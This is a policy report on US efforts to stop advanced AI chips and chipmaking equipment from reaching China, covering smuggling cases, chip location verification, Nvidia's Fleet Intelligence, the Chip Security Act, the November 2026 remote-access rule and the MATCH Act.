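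In July 2025 the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia processors had entered China in three months. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be 20,000 chips a quarter, or 80,000 a year. The two estimates are therefore compatible, but the first has such a wide range that this is only weak confirmation.

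If one smuggled chip did the work of two Huawei Ascends, even the median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips would equal 280,000 Ascends. That is more than half the number Patel and colleagues think Huawei shipped in 2024.

Prosecutors give firmer figures, but only for individual schemes. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, in which a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports.

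A week later, the department accused two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send China 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act*. That is about $283,000 each, far more than one chip costs and close to the price of a server holding eight, so the case probably concerned about 600 servers, or several thousand chips.

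Smugglers usually begin with a legitimate sale to an approved buyer and then pass the goods through other companies. In one case CNAS describes, the buyer of 2,400 chips installed them in a Malaysian data centre, where inspectors could see them, before sending them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, but exposing one can take investigators years.

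### The Megaspeed affair

In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres full of Nvidia chips. At a US Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's inspectors look at some of the boxes, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

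Congress had become interested after learning of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. China has denied the allegation, and Jensen Huang denies giving her sensitive information.

Huang told the senators that computers with Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally, but that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted any. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading investors with earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. The testimony shows how little a manufacturer may know about its chips after selling them, even when its own staff visit the buildings, but it doesn't establish what Megaspeed did.

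There is also a dispute over what the government knew. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what warnings the company received. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear on 17 December, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026) in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

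### How a chip can show where it is

A location check uses the cryptographic key that the manufacturer puts into a chip at the factory. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and returns it. The signature shows which chip answered. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old answer.

No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

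maximum distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal has made a round trip of at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Hainan, an island in the far south of China, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not there or on the Chinese mainland.

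A cautious inspector would assume the signal travels at 300 kilometres per millisecond, the speed of light in air, because part of the route might be a radio link. This raises the limit to 1,500 kilometres, which still excludes Hainan.

A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the fibre calculation puts the chip within 2,500 kilometres. That circle includes part of southern China, but the chip could just as well be in Malaysia behind a congested network. An owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a chip in China can appear farther away than it is but not nearer.

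The server also has to be close to the chip. Hanoi is about 130 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there could confirm that a chip in the same city was outside China only if the reply came within 1.3 milliseconds. Signing the number and passing through network equipment could easily take longer. Countries next to China would need ordinary inspections as well.

A location check can't show who is using the chip. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complaining of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips would pass every location check, and separate rules govern remote access. A missing response is also ambiguous, because a smuggled chip that its owner has disconnected looks the same as a broken one. The method also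 depends on the key staying inside the chip, since anyone with a copy could answer the check from somewhere else.

### What Nvidia has deployed

Nvidia offers a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia, a program on the customer's server collects signed measurements of each chip's firmware and configuration, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values daily or on request. The program, whose source code is public, only reads data, so it can't disable a chip.

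Nvidia's technical description explains these identity checks in detail but not how the service determines location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. The service was optional at first. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that the location feature can indicate which country a chip is in.

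On 30 November 2026, three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It also said it would keep inspecting customers' sites.

Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 chips. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 production at the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Even if each new chip did the work of ten H100s, Nvidia would make 2.3 million chips that year, and the service's total would equal about 4 percent of that number. Nvidia's announcement also leaves out foreign companies that buy chips for their own use, and a smuggler might pose as one.

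### Licences that run out

A location check only helps officials decide where to look. Under what CNAS calls offline licensing, the chip itself would enforce the rule. The chipmaker or a regulator would issue a signed licence file that allows a specific chip to perform a set number of operations. The chip would check the file's signature, much as it already checks its firmware, and count down the operations as it performed them. When the allowance ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until the owner installed a new licence.

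An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a licence for 30 days at full speed would allow about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations. An owner of 10,000 such chips would need licences for 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations a month. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, as Ansari notes. A regulator could therefore see from the licences, in advance, which owners had enough computing power to cross that line, but not whether an owner had spent it on one large model or on thousands of small jobs.

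CNAS also describes a limit on how many chips can exchange data at high speed. Training a leading model requires thousands of chips that constantly share results. If each chip could communicate quickly with only a small group of others, the owner could still use the chips for many ordinary tasks but would struggle to train such a model. The exporter could adjust the limit as training methods changed.

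For licences to work, the chip has to count its operations in a way the owner can't alter. Ansari compares three designs:

- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts its operations, but its makers intended these counters for finding faults. Firmware can read them, and Ansari considers this the weakest design against a determined owner.
- **Many small blocks.** Each block would check the licence and control one essential part of the chip. With 10,000 blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, they would add 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but they would be physically exposed across the chip.
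- **A separate guard processor.** It would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. One enclosure is easier to protect, but an attacker who breaks it defeats the whole system. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes putting the licence check in firmware and using the signing and rollback protection that Nvidia's chips already have. This would avoid most of this engineering and be much quicker to introduce. But CNAS warns that commercial security features generally aren't built to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and a government that wants smuggled chips to work would be such an attacker.

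| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Firmware that must carry the maker's signature | Deployed, for general security |
| Signed identity checks | Deployed on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips |
| Location from reply times | New in 2025 as an option; Nvidia is making it compulsory for some foreign customers |
| Remote deactivation of particular features | Some chip firms offer it commercially |
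| Tamper-resistant counting of operations | Proposed; Ansari found no working prototype |
| Licences that limit an AI chip's operations | Proposed |
| Limits on how many chips can work together | Proposed |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. If work began in earnest at the end of 2026, tamper-resistant counting would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

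### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make the Commerce Department require checks on exported AI chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in private technical discussions that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. However, its decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds suggests that Foster's account is right.

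The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) records the vote as 42 to 0. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost BIS $12 million through 2031, enough for ten extra employees. That is little compared with the value of the chips in a single smuggling case, but ten people could not follow up many missing chips.

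In June, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would require every exported AI chip for data centres to have a "chip security mechanism". This mechanism could be a location check from a trusted server, a periodic inspection, or regular statements from a reliable company that it still controls the chips. The Commerce Department could choose different methods for different regions and buyers, and could keep a register of where each chip is and who uses it.

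Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on the options, 270 days to propose a rule and a year to finalize it. After two years it would assess whether stronger mechanisms were needed, and it could then take up to two more years to require them. The report would also consider easing export restrictions for chips with approved mechanisms, similar to the reward CNAS recommends.

Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a location check that needs new hardware, or a feature that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. It does not forbid them either, so a future administration could argue that it had the power to add them, probably against strong industry resistance.

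Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman has no legal training and was criticising the committee's version, but Huizenga's text uses the same word, and the Malaysian case shows why this matters. Rehman also thinks a year is too long, though the deadlines are upper limits and Commerce could act sooner.

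The defence bill that House leaders released on 8 December 2026 would require safeguards against diversion for exported data-centre AI chips. This could cover chips that companies in allied countries import, and Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) makes this point about South Korea. The bill also contains measures on chip sales, remote access and chipmaking equipment, including the MATCH Act. Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the House could vote within days, but the bill would still need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

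### Switching off a lithography machine

Chipmaking machines may already have a remote shutdown control of the kind still only proposed for AI chips. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable TSMC's EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. Neither company has publicly demonstrated such a shutdown, and outsiders don't know how it would work or whether a factory's engineers could reverse it.

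The report covered EUV machines, not the DUV machines in China. An occupied Taiwanese factory is also a special case, because TSMC would presumably want the machines to stop. A Chinese owner of a DUV machine would want it to keep running, and could disconnect it from outside networks before a dispute became serious.

Even without a remote shutdown, ASML could gradually put those machines out of use by withholding engineers and spare parts. A shutdown would work faster, but it could spoil the wafers in production and would show every other ASML customer that its own machines might be stopped one day. Withdrawing service would also damage trust somewhat, although customers already know they depend on it.

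### Back doors, lost sales and older chips

Anything that lets a supplier control a chip remotely could let a hacker do so too. CNAS gives the example of the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the US National Security Agency that had serious security flaws and let officials read users' private data. Supporters of location checks reply that a chip only has to sign a number and doesn't have to reveal anything about its work. This is a good answer for location checks, but it is much less convincing for licences that can stop a chip, because someone who stole the signing key or blocked the supply of new licences could shut down many data centres at once.

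China made a similar accusation in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20 chip and pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. The regulator published no evidence of either, and Beijing had its own reasons for wanting companies to buy Chinese chips. But the worry has some basis, because a buyer who trusts today's firmware has no guarantee about the next version. Publishing the monitoring program's code helps only partly, since the chip's own firmware matters more.

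The industry also fears that foreign customers will choose chips without American tracking. For now they have few alternatives, because Huawei makes far too few chips to replace Nvidia's. That will change if Chinese production grows, so under Huizenga's text, Commerce would assess foreign competition every year. It could waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American companies and ordinary export controls couldn't solve the problem. A waiver would protect sales but weaken the tracking system just as buyers gained alternatives.

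A new requirement would not affect the chips that smugglers have already taken to China. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, but it can verify signed measurements only from the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Hopper chips have factory keys, so Nvidia might be able to extend the checks to those whose owners cooperate. As for chips whose owners don't cooperate, supporters can reply that the newest chips are the most valuable to smugglers and that older ones wear out or become outdated. Chinese companies could still use the older chips for years, especially if Huawei's chips remain slower than the H100.

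## 2024–2026: rules on remote access to computing power

A developer in Beijing can train a model on a chip in Malaysia by sending in data over a network and downloading the result, and the chip can still pass every location check. Until November 2026, American export law did not generally stop data centres abroad from offering this service. It now requires a licence for large rentals to Chinese companies and relies on data centre operators to identify their customers.

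### Why renting was not exporting

Export law deals with goods, software and technology that cross a border. When a company rents a chip abroad, only the company's data and results travel. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. After October 2022, an exporter needed a licence to ship an H100 to Shanghai, but a Malaysian data centre could still rent the same chip to a Shanghai company without one.

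Chinese companies made large plans around remote access. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, using data from SemiAnalysis, projected that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. Malaysia had only about 100 megawatts in 2023. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 628 megawatts could run about 450,000 of them. That is half of Huawei's expected 2026 output, measured in H100s. The actual number of chips is probably lower, because ByteDance also needs ordinary servers and only about half of Malaysia's planned capacity suits the newest AI chips.

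### Checking customers and counting chips

Washington's first proposal came from the Commerce Department in January 2024. It would have required American providers of "infrastructure as a service", which rent out raw computing power, to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations* lists this kind of cloud service among the subjects of that year's new security measures.

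The proposal would have given the government information without stopping anyone from renting computing power. A Chinese company that gave its real name could have remained a customer. The proposal also wouldn't have covered a Malaysian provider renting out its own chips. Commerce had not finalized it when the Biden administration left office in January 2025.

The administration had meanwhile begun putting conditions on the data centres themselves. In autumn 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* let the agency approve trusted data centres abroad in advance, so they could receive AI chips faster. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, turned this into a worldwide system.

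The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The first was the United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which could import as many advanced chips as they wanted. China and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the third tier and could expect refusal. All other countries, from Switzerland and Poland to Malaysia and Yemen, were in the second tier, and each could import chips equal to 49,901 H100s through 2027.

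The cap limited total computing power rather than the number of chips, so it allowed fewer chips of each new generation. CSIS calculates that 50,000 H100s are equivalent to about 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300s. Orders of up to 1,699 H100s did not count towards the cap or need a licence. A company from a second-tier country could get its own allowance of up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027 if it met strict security conditions and cut its supply chain ties with China.

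Large American cloud companies could get a general approval to build abroad. In return, they had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country. They also had to meet 19 requirements, such as guarding chips in transit, vetting staff and disposing of old equipment, and notify the authorities if anyone trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its guidance that chips going to these approved companies did not count against the host country's cap. A country like Malaysia could therefore have hosted far more than 50,000 chips, as long as American companies ran most of them.

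CSIS says the aim was to leave less surplus computing power in places from which it could reach China, and to keep second-tier countries at least a generation behind the leading models. The cap would not have guaranteed the second aim, because a country's full allowance of 50,000 H100s, running at 40 percent of full speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. But the country would have had to put the whole allowance into one project, and most would have divided it among many companies.

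### Why the Diffusion Rule failed

The American chip industry's association, SIA (2025), called the rule "poorly calibrated". It objected that the rule imposed worldwide licensing on mainstream computing products, whatever the customer used them for, although BIS had said the rule would address only the starkest risks. Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have taken the company over the 7 percent limit.

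The United States and its first-tier partners already had over three quarters of the world's AI data centre capacity, so supporters could argue that most countries would hardly notice a cap. CSIS thought the cap would still do political damage, because forbidding a country to try to lead in AI is very different from telling it that it is unlikely to succeed. It expected some second-tier governments to respond by building a modest set of AI technologies that didn't depend on Washington or Beijing. The rule also controlled the weights (the learned numbers) of some advanced models but exempted openly published ones, which gave second-tier countries a reason to prefer open models, many of them Chinese.

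Companies generally had to comply from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody had time to find out who was right. BIS formally repealed most of the rule in November 2026.

### A bill to control access itself

Congress considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in April 2025 (congress.wiki, *Remote Access Security Act*). The bill would add remote access to the exports and transfers that BIS may already regulate. BIS could then require a licence before a foreign person used a controlled chip over the internet, if such use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy (quoted in Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security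 Act*).

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, notes that new controls on AI chips had drawn attention to a possible gap in BIS's powers over cloud services. The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and BIS then acted under existing law.

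### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule on remote access, which took effect three days later without prior public comment. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written.

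The rule attaches a condition to the chips rather than declaring cloud computing to be an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip now needs a licence if they know that it will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to a company that is based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the restriction as covering data centres in embargoed countries, but the rule's text applies it to data centres "wherever located".

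The Bureau of Industry and Security calls this a "logical extension" of its existing controls, since Chinese companies already needed a licence to receive such chips anywhere in the world. It will decide on applications case by case.

The rule also covers changes of use after shipment. Otherwise, an operator could avoid it by buying chips for a Malaysian bank and renting them to a Chinese company a month later. If a data centre starts to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence, even though no chip has moved. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies whether or not the party holding the chips took part in the original sale. The rule applies even to chips in foreign-made servers, because it has no minimum share of American content.

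The large advantage of this approach over the 2024 proposal is that it applies the same condition to nearly all cloud companies, American or foreign, because nearly all of them use American chips. Under the 2024 proposal, a customer turned away by an American company could have gone to a Malaysian or Japanese one. But the approach seems to leave a gap at home. A chip that stays in the United States has not been exported, so a Chinese company renting it from an American data centre appears to fall outside the licence requirement. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap.

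### What counts as significant

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, which BIS calculates from a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and about 760 H100s reach the threshold. A GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, so 200 of them are enough. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, so a customer with three full racks is over the threshold.

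The threshold is very low for a company like ByteDance. Three racks drawing 130 kilowatts each use about 0.4 megawatts, and ByteDance plans more than a thousand times that capacity in Malaysia. At 40 percent of full speed, a customer just under the threshold would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the European Union's extra obligations begin. The threshold is therefore high enough for start-ups and ordinary business software, but too low for training a leading model.

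Chinese companies could try to avoid the limit by renting slightly less than that amount in each of many places. BIS anticipated this by adding up the computing power of "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This should work fairly well against large training runs, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. It works less well against a company that wants to serve a finished model to users, because the company could run copies in twenty data centres that don't communicate with each other, and no operator would know about the other nineteen.

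The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS considers these harmless. The exemption probably spares some of the largest Chinese tenants much disruption, since ByteDance and the online retailer Alibaba both depend on recommendations. But the same chips can also train a language model, and an operator may find it hard to tell when a customer has switched to training one.

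### Five countries under suspicion

The second part of the rule applies regardless of who rents the chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed, which according to Stan are monthly.

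Oracle would have hit a cap in Malaysia under the Diffusion Rule but can now expand there without a country licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. The new rule covers five countries instead of most of the world and sets no national quotas, but like the Diffusion Rule it favours American operators.

BIS will also monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export control system. It could put the individuals and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily forbid exports to them. Penalising a whole country is a form of ecosystem leverage, since an honest Malaysian data centre could lose its chip supply because its government failed to stop a dishonest one.

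### A Chinese tenant in Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has many new data centres. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. A simplified, invented case shows how the new rule would treat such an arrangement.

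A Malaysian cloud company orders four racks of GB300s and installs them in a leased building. Its customer is a company registered in Singapore, whose ultimate parent is in Hangzhou. The exporter needs a licence to ship the racks because the cloud company is Malaysian. The customer's Chinese parent may create a second licence requirement, depending on how much computing power the customer rents and for what purpose.

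| What the tenant rents | TPP | Licence needed for serving a Chinese-owned company? |
|---|---|---|
| Two racks | 8.6 million | No |
| Three racks | 13.0 million | Yes |
| Two racks in Johor and one in a linked data centre | 13.0 million | Yes |
| Four racks, used only to recommend products to shoppers | 17.3 million | No |

The exporter and the cloud company must both investigate the tenant renting the computing power, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. A tenant's registration in Singapore doesn't matter if they trace its parent company to Hangzhou. They can't avoid asking, because "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable.

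If the tenant starts with two racks and asks for a third a year later, the cloud company needs a licence before handing it over. If the tenant already had three racks before the rule appeared, the cloud company has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". If an American company ran the site, it could import the racks without a country licence, but it would still need a licence to rent three of them to this tenant.

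The rule does not make clear to what extent earlier rentals were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about earlier deployments "contestable". This is understandable, because BIS had told the industry since 2009 that cloud computing was not an export.

### What a cloud provider can and cannot see

A cloud provider's billing records let it continuously monitor how customers use its chips, which no exporter or lithography company can do after a sale.

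What each company can see depends on how the parties divide the work. In its guidance on the Diffusion Rule, BIS recognised that separate companies may own a data centre, guard it, own its chips, handle its computer security and use its computing power. A landlord who supplies only space and electricity sees how much power the building draws, but not which jobs the chips run. In the Johor case, YTL, Speedmatrix and Alibaba would each have known different things.

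Even a provider that runs the whole site has three serious blind spots:

- **The real customer.** A shell company can rent chips and pass on the access. The provider sees a valid account and payments that arrive on time.
- **The purpose.** A customer who rents whole machines usually controls the software on them and can encrypt the data. The provider has to infer from patterns whether the customer is training a chatbot or ranking videos.
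- **The result.** A finished model is a file. Once the customer has downloaded it, the provider can't know where it runs or who uses it.

Providers also have little commercial reason to investigate their tenants closely. A tenant that fills most of a building may account for most of its revenue, and an operator that discovers the tenant has a Chinese parent company must apply for a licence or lose the tenant. The main reason to check anyway is that the operator will want Nvidia's next generation of chips, so one that plans to stay in business for a decade has much more to lose than a shell company created for one contract.

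BIS relies on customer checks even inside China. In January 2026 it opened the way for case-by-case sales of chips like the H200, and the conditions published in the Federal Register required the Chinese recipient to screen its users and prevent unauthorised remote access. Unlike a Malaysian operator, which has to fear its own government as well as Washington, a Chinese operator would be enforcing American rules against companies that its government may want to help.

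When cloud providers cooperate, they can act faster than any other supplier in the chain. The chips are in the provider's building, and the customer reaches them with a password or digital key, which the provider can cancel within seconds to end access. ASML can only withhold servicing from a machine it has sold, which takes months to have an effect.

The 90-day transition is long enough for a large training run. In that time, a tenant with 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, again assuming 40 percent of full speed, which is 30 times the European threshold. A Chinese company that loses access to chips in Malaysia also keeps every model it has already trained on them, just as Huawei kept the dies it had already received from TSMC.

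### Malaysia's first weeks under the rule

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying it closes a gap China had used "for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Morrison Foerster is advising data centre operators and chip companies to consider objecting before the comment period ends on 19 January 2027, particularly to the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

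China's commerce ministry had already objected to this kind of licensing in January 2025, when it condemned the Diffusion Rule. But China didn't break off the trade truce over the November rule.

Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Two days after BIS released the rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply. He also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they affect services to third parties (The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026)). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117 approved data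 centre projects once it had an official answer. The government was also preparing to warn operators about companies on American blacklists.

Malaysia was already considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips four days before BIS released the rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). European governments did almost the opposite in 1982, when they ordered their companies to ignore American sanctions on the Soviet pipeline, but Malaysia has no substitute for Nvidia's chips and much less influence in Washington. If the law passes, Malaysian inspectors could check buildings that BIS can't enter without permission. That might do more for enforcement than the American paperwork, although a government that depends on data centre investment may not want to find many violations.

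The evidence on economic effects is thin and partly predates the rule. Teoh (2026) reported on 13 November, in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that, according to bankers, lenders had halted about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres. The rule did not yet exist, so the halt must reflect the smuggling investigations and fear of new controls. Mustaffa (2026) reported in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that by 25 November investors and lenders were reassessing the risks of projects that depended on Chinese demand. Malaysia had attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of the year, so even a modest decline would be expensive.

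None of these figures measures how much computing power Chinese companies have lost. Existing tenants can stay until mid-February without a licence, and BIS may license some of them after that. A better early sign would be whether ByteDance and Alibaba give up capacity in Johor or whether their landlords start describing it as capacity for recommendations.

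## 2026: the MATCH Act and the dispute over allied controls

In 2026 Congress turned from existing chips to the machines that make new ones, many of which come from the Netherlands and Japan. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would give American allies a deadline to stop selling certain chipmaking machines to China, and the United States would restrict the sales itself if they missed it. House leaders put a softened version into the annual defence bill on 8 December, and as of 9 December the House had not yet voted on it.

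### A deadline for the allies

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the bill on 2 April with ten co-sponsors, five from each party. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), sets this timetable, counted from the day the bill becomes law:

1. Immediately, BIS and the State Department start asking every allied country that makes chokepoint equipment to stop selling it to China, and to stop supplying or servicing China's most important chip factories.
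2. Within 60 days, they send Congress a list of the equipment and the factories, which they update every year.
3. Within 90 days, they tell Congress which governments have not agreed and what incentives might persuade them.
4. Within 150 days, they either certify that every supplier country has adopted the controls or name those that haven't.
5. If they can't certify this, they must extend American law to the equipment that the named countries export, and refuse all applications to service machines in the listed factories.

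Equipment counts as a chokepoint if American law can apply to it and no "country of concern", such as China or Russia, makes a comparable product in high volume. The two agencies could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the defence and energy secretaries agree. To do so, they would have to certify that an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls, and report what they have done to prevent Chinese stockpiling.

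Chinese companies could also stockpile machines during the first 150 days. At the 2024 rate of about 90 immersion machines a year, they would receive about 37 in that time, or 59 if the agencies used the full extension. Either number is several times what Huawei needs to make a year's worth of AI chips.

Once an ally had adopted all the controls, the United States could lift its own restrictions on exports from that country. If the agencies determined that the ally had later weakened its controls, they would have to restore the American ones within 60 days of that determination. The law would expire after five years.

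These last provisions make the bill a form of ecosystem leverage. They require more of allies than the exemption in the American rules of December 2024 does. Under the MATCH Act, an ally would have to refuse the sales or achieve "the same practical effect" some other way, so it could no longer satisfy the US government by requiring licences and then granting most of them. American officials would also judge how Dutch officials handle applications under Dutch law, which helps explain the anger in The Hague.

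### One American part is enough

The bill covers any foreign machine with "more than zero percent" of controlled American content, so a single controlled American part is enough. An ASML immersion machine costs around $65 million, judging by Fedasiuk and Torres's sales estimates. Under the usual 25 percent threshold, it would fall under American law only if it contained more than about $16 million of such parts.

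A machine also counts if it contains practically any chip. BIS already uses both tests in its regulations, but it can change the regulations or grant exemptions. The bill would put the tests into a statute and apply them to allies that don't cooperate.

The bill also lets the agencies restrict what American suppliers may sell to foreign toolmakers. For example, ASML gets light sources from Cymer in California, and BIS could let Cymer ship them only on condition that the finished machines stay out of China. Because this condition would apply to goods leaving the United States, it would be much harder to challenge as extraterritorial than a claim of control over a whole Dutch machine because of one chip inside it.

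A threat to cut ASML off completely from Cymer's light sources would not be very credible, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel need ASML's machines too. ASML could also try to buy more from Gigaphoton, a Japanese maker of light sources, but it would have to adapt and test its machines first.

### How the text changed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved several export control bills on 22 April. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reported that the bills were likely to draw objections from the White House and industry. Baumgartner had already softened the MATCH Act in the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In June he proposed a third version as an amendment to the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives).

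| | Introduced, 2 April | Committee text, April | Proposed amendment, June | Defence bill, 8 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline** | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days | 150 days |
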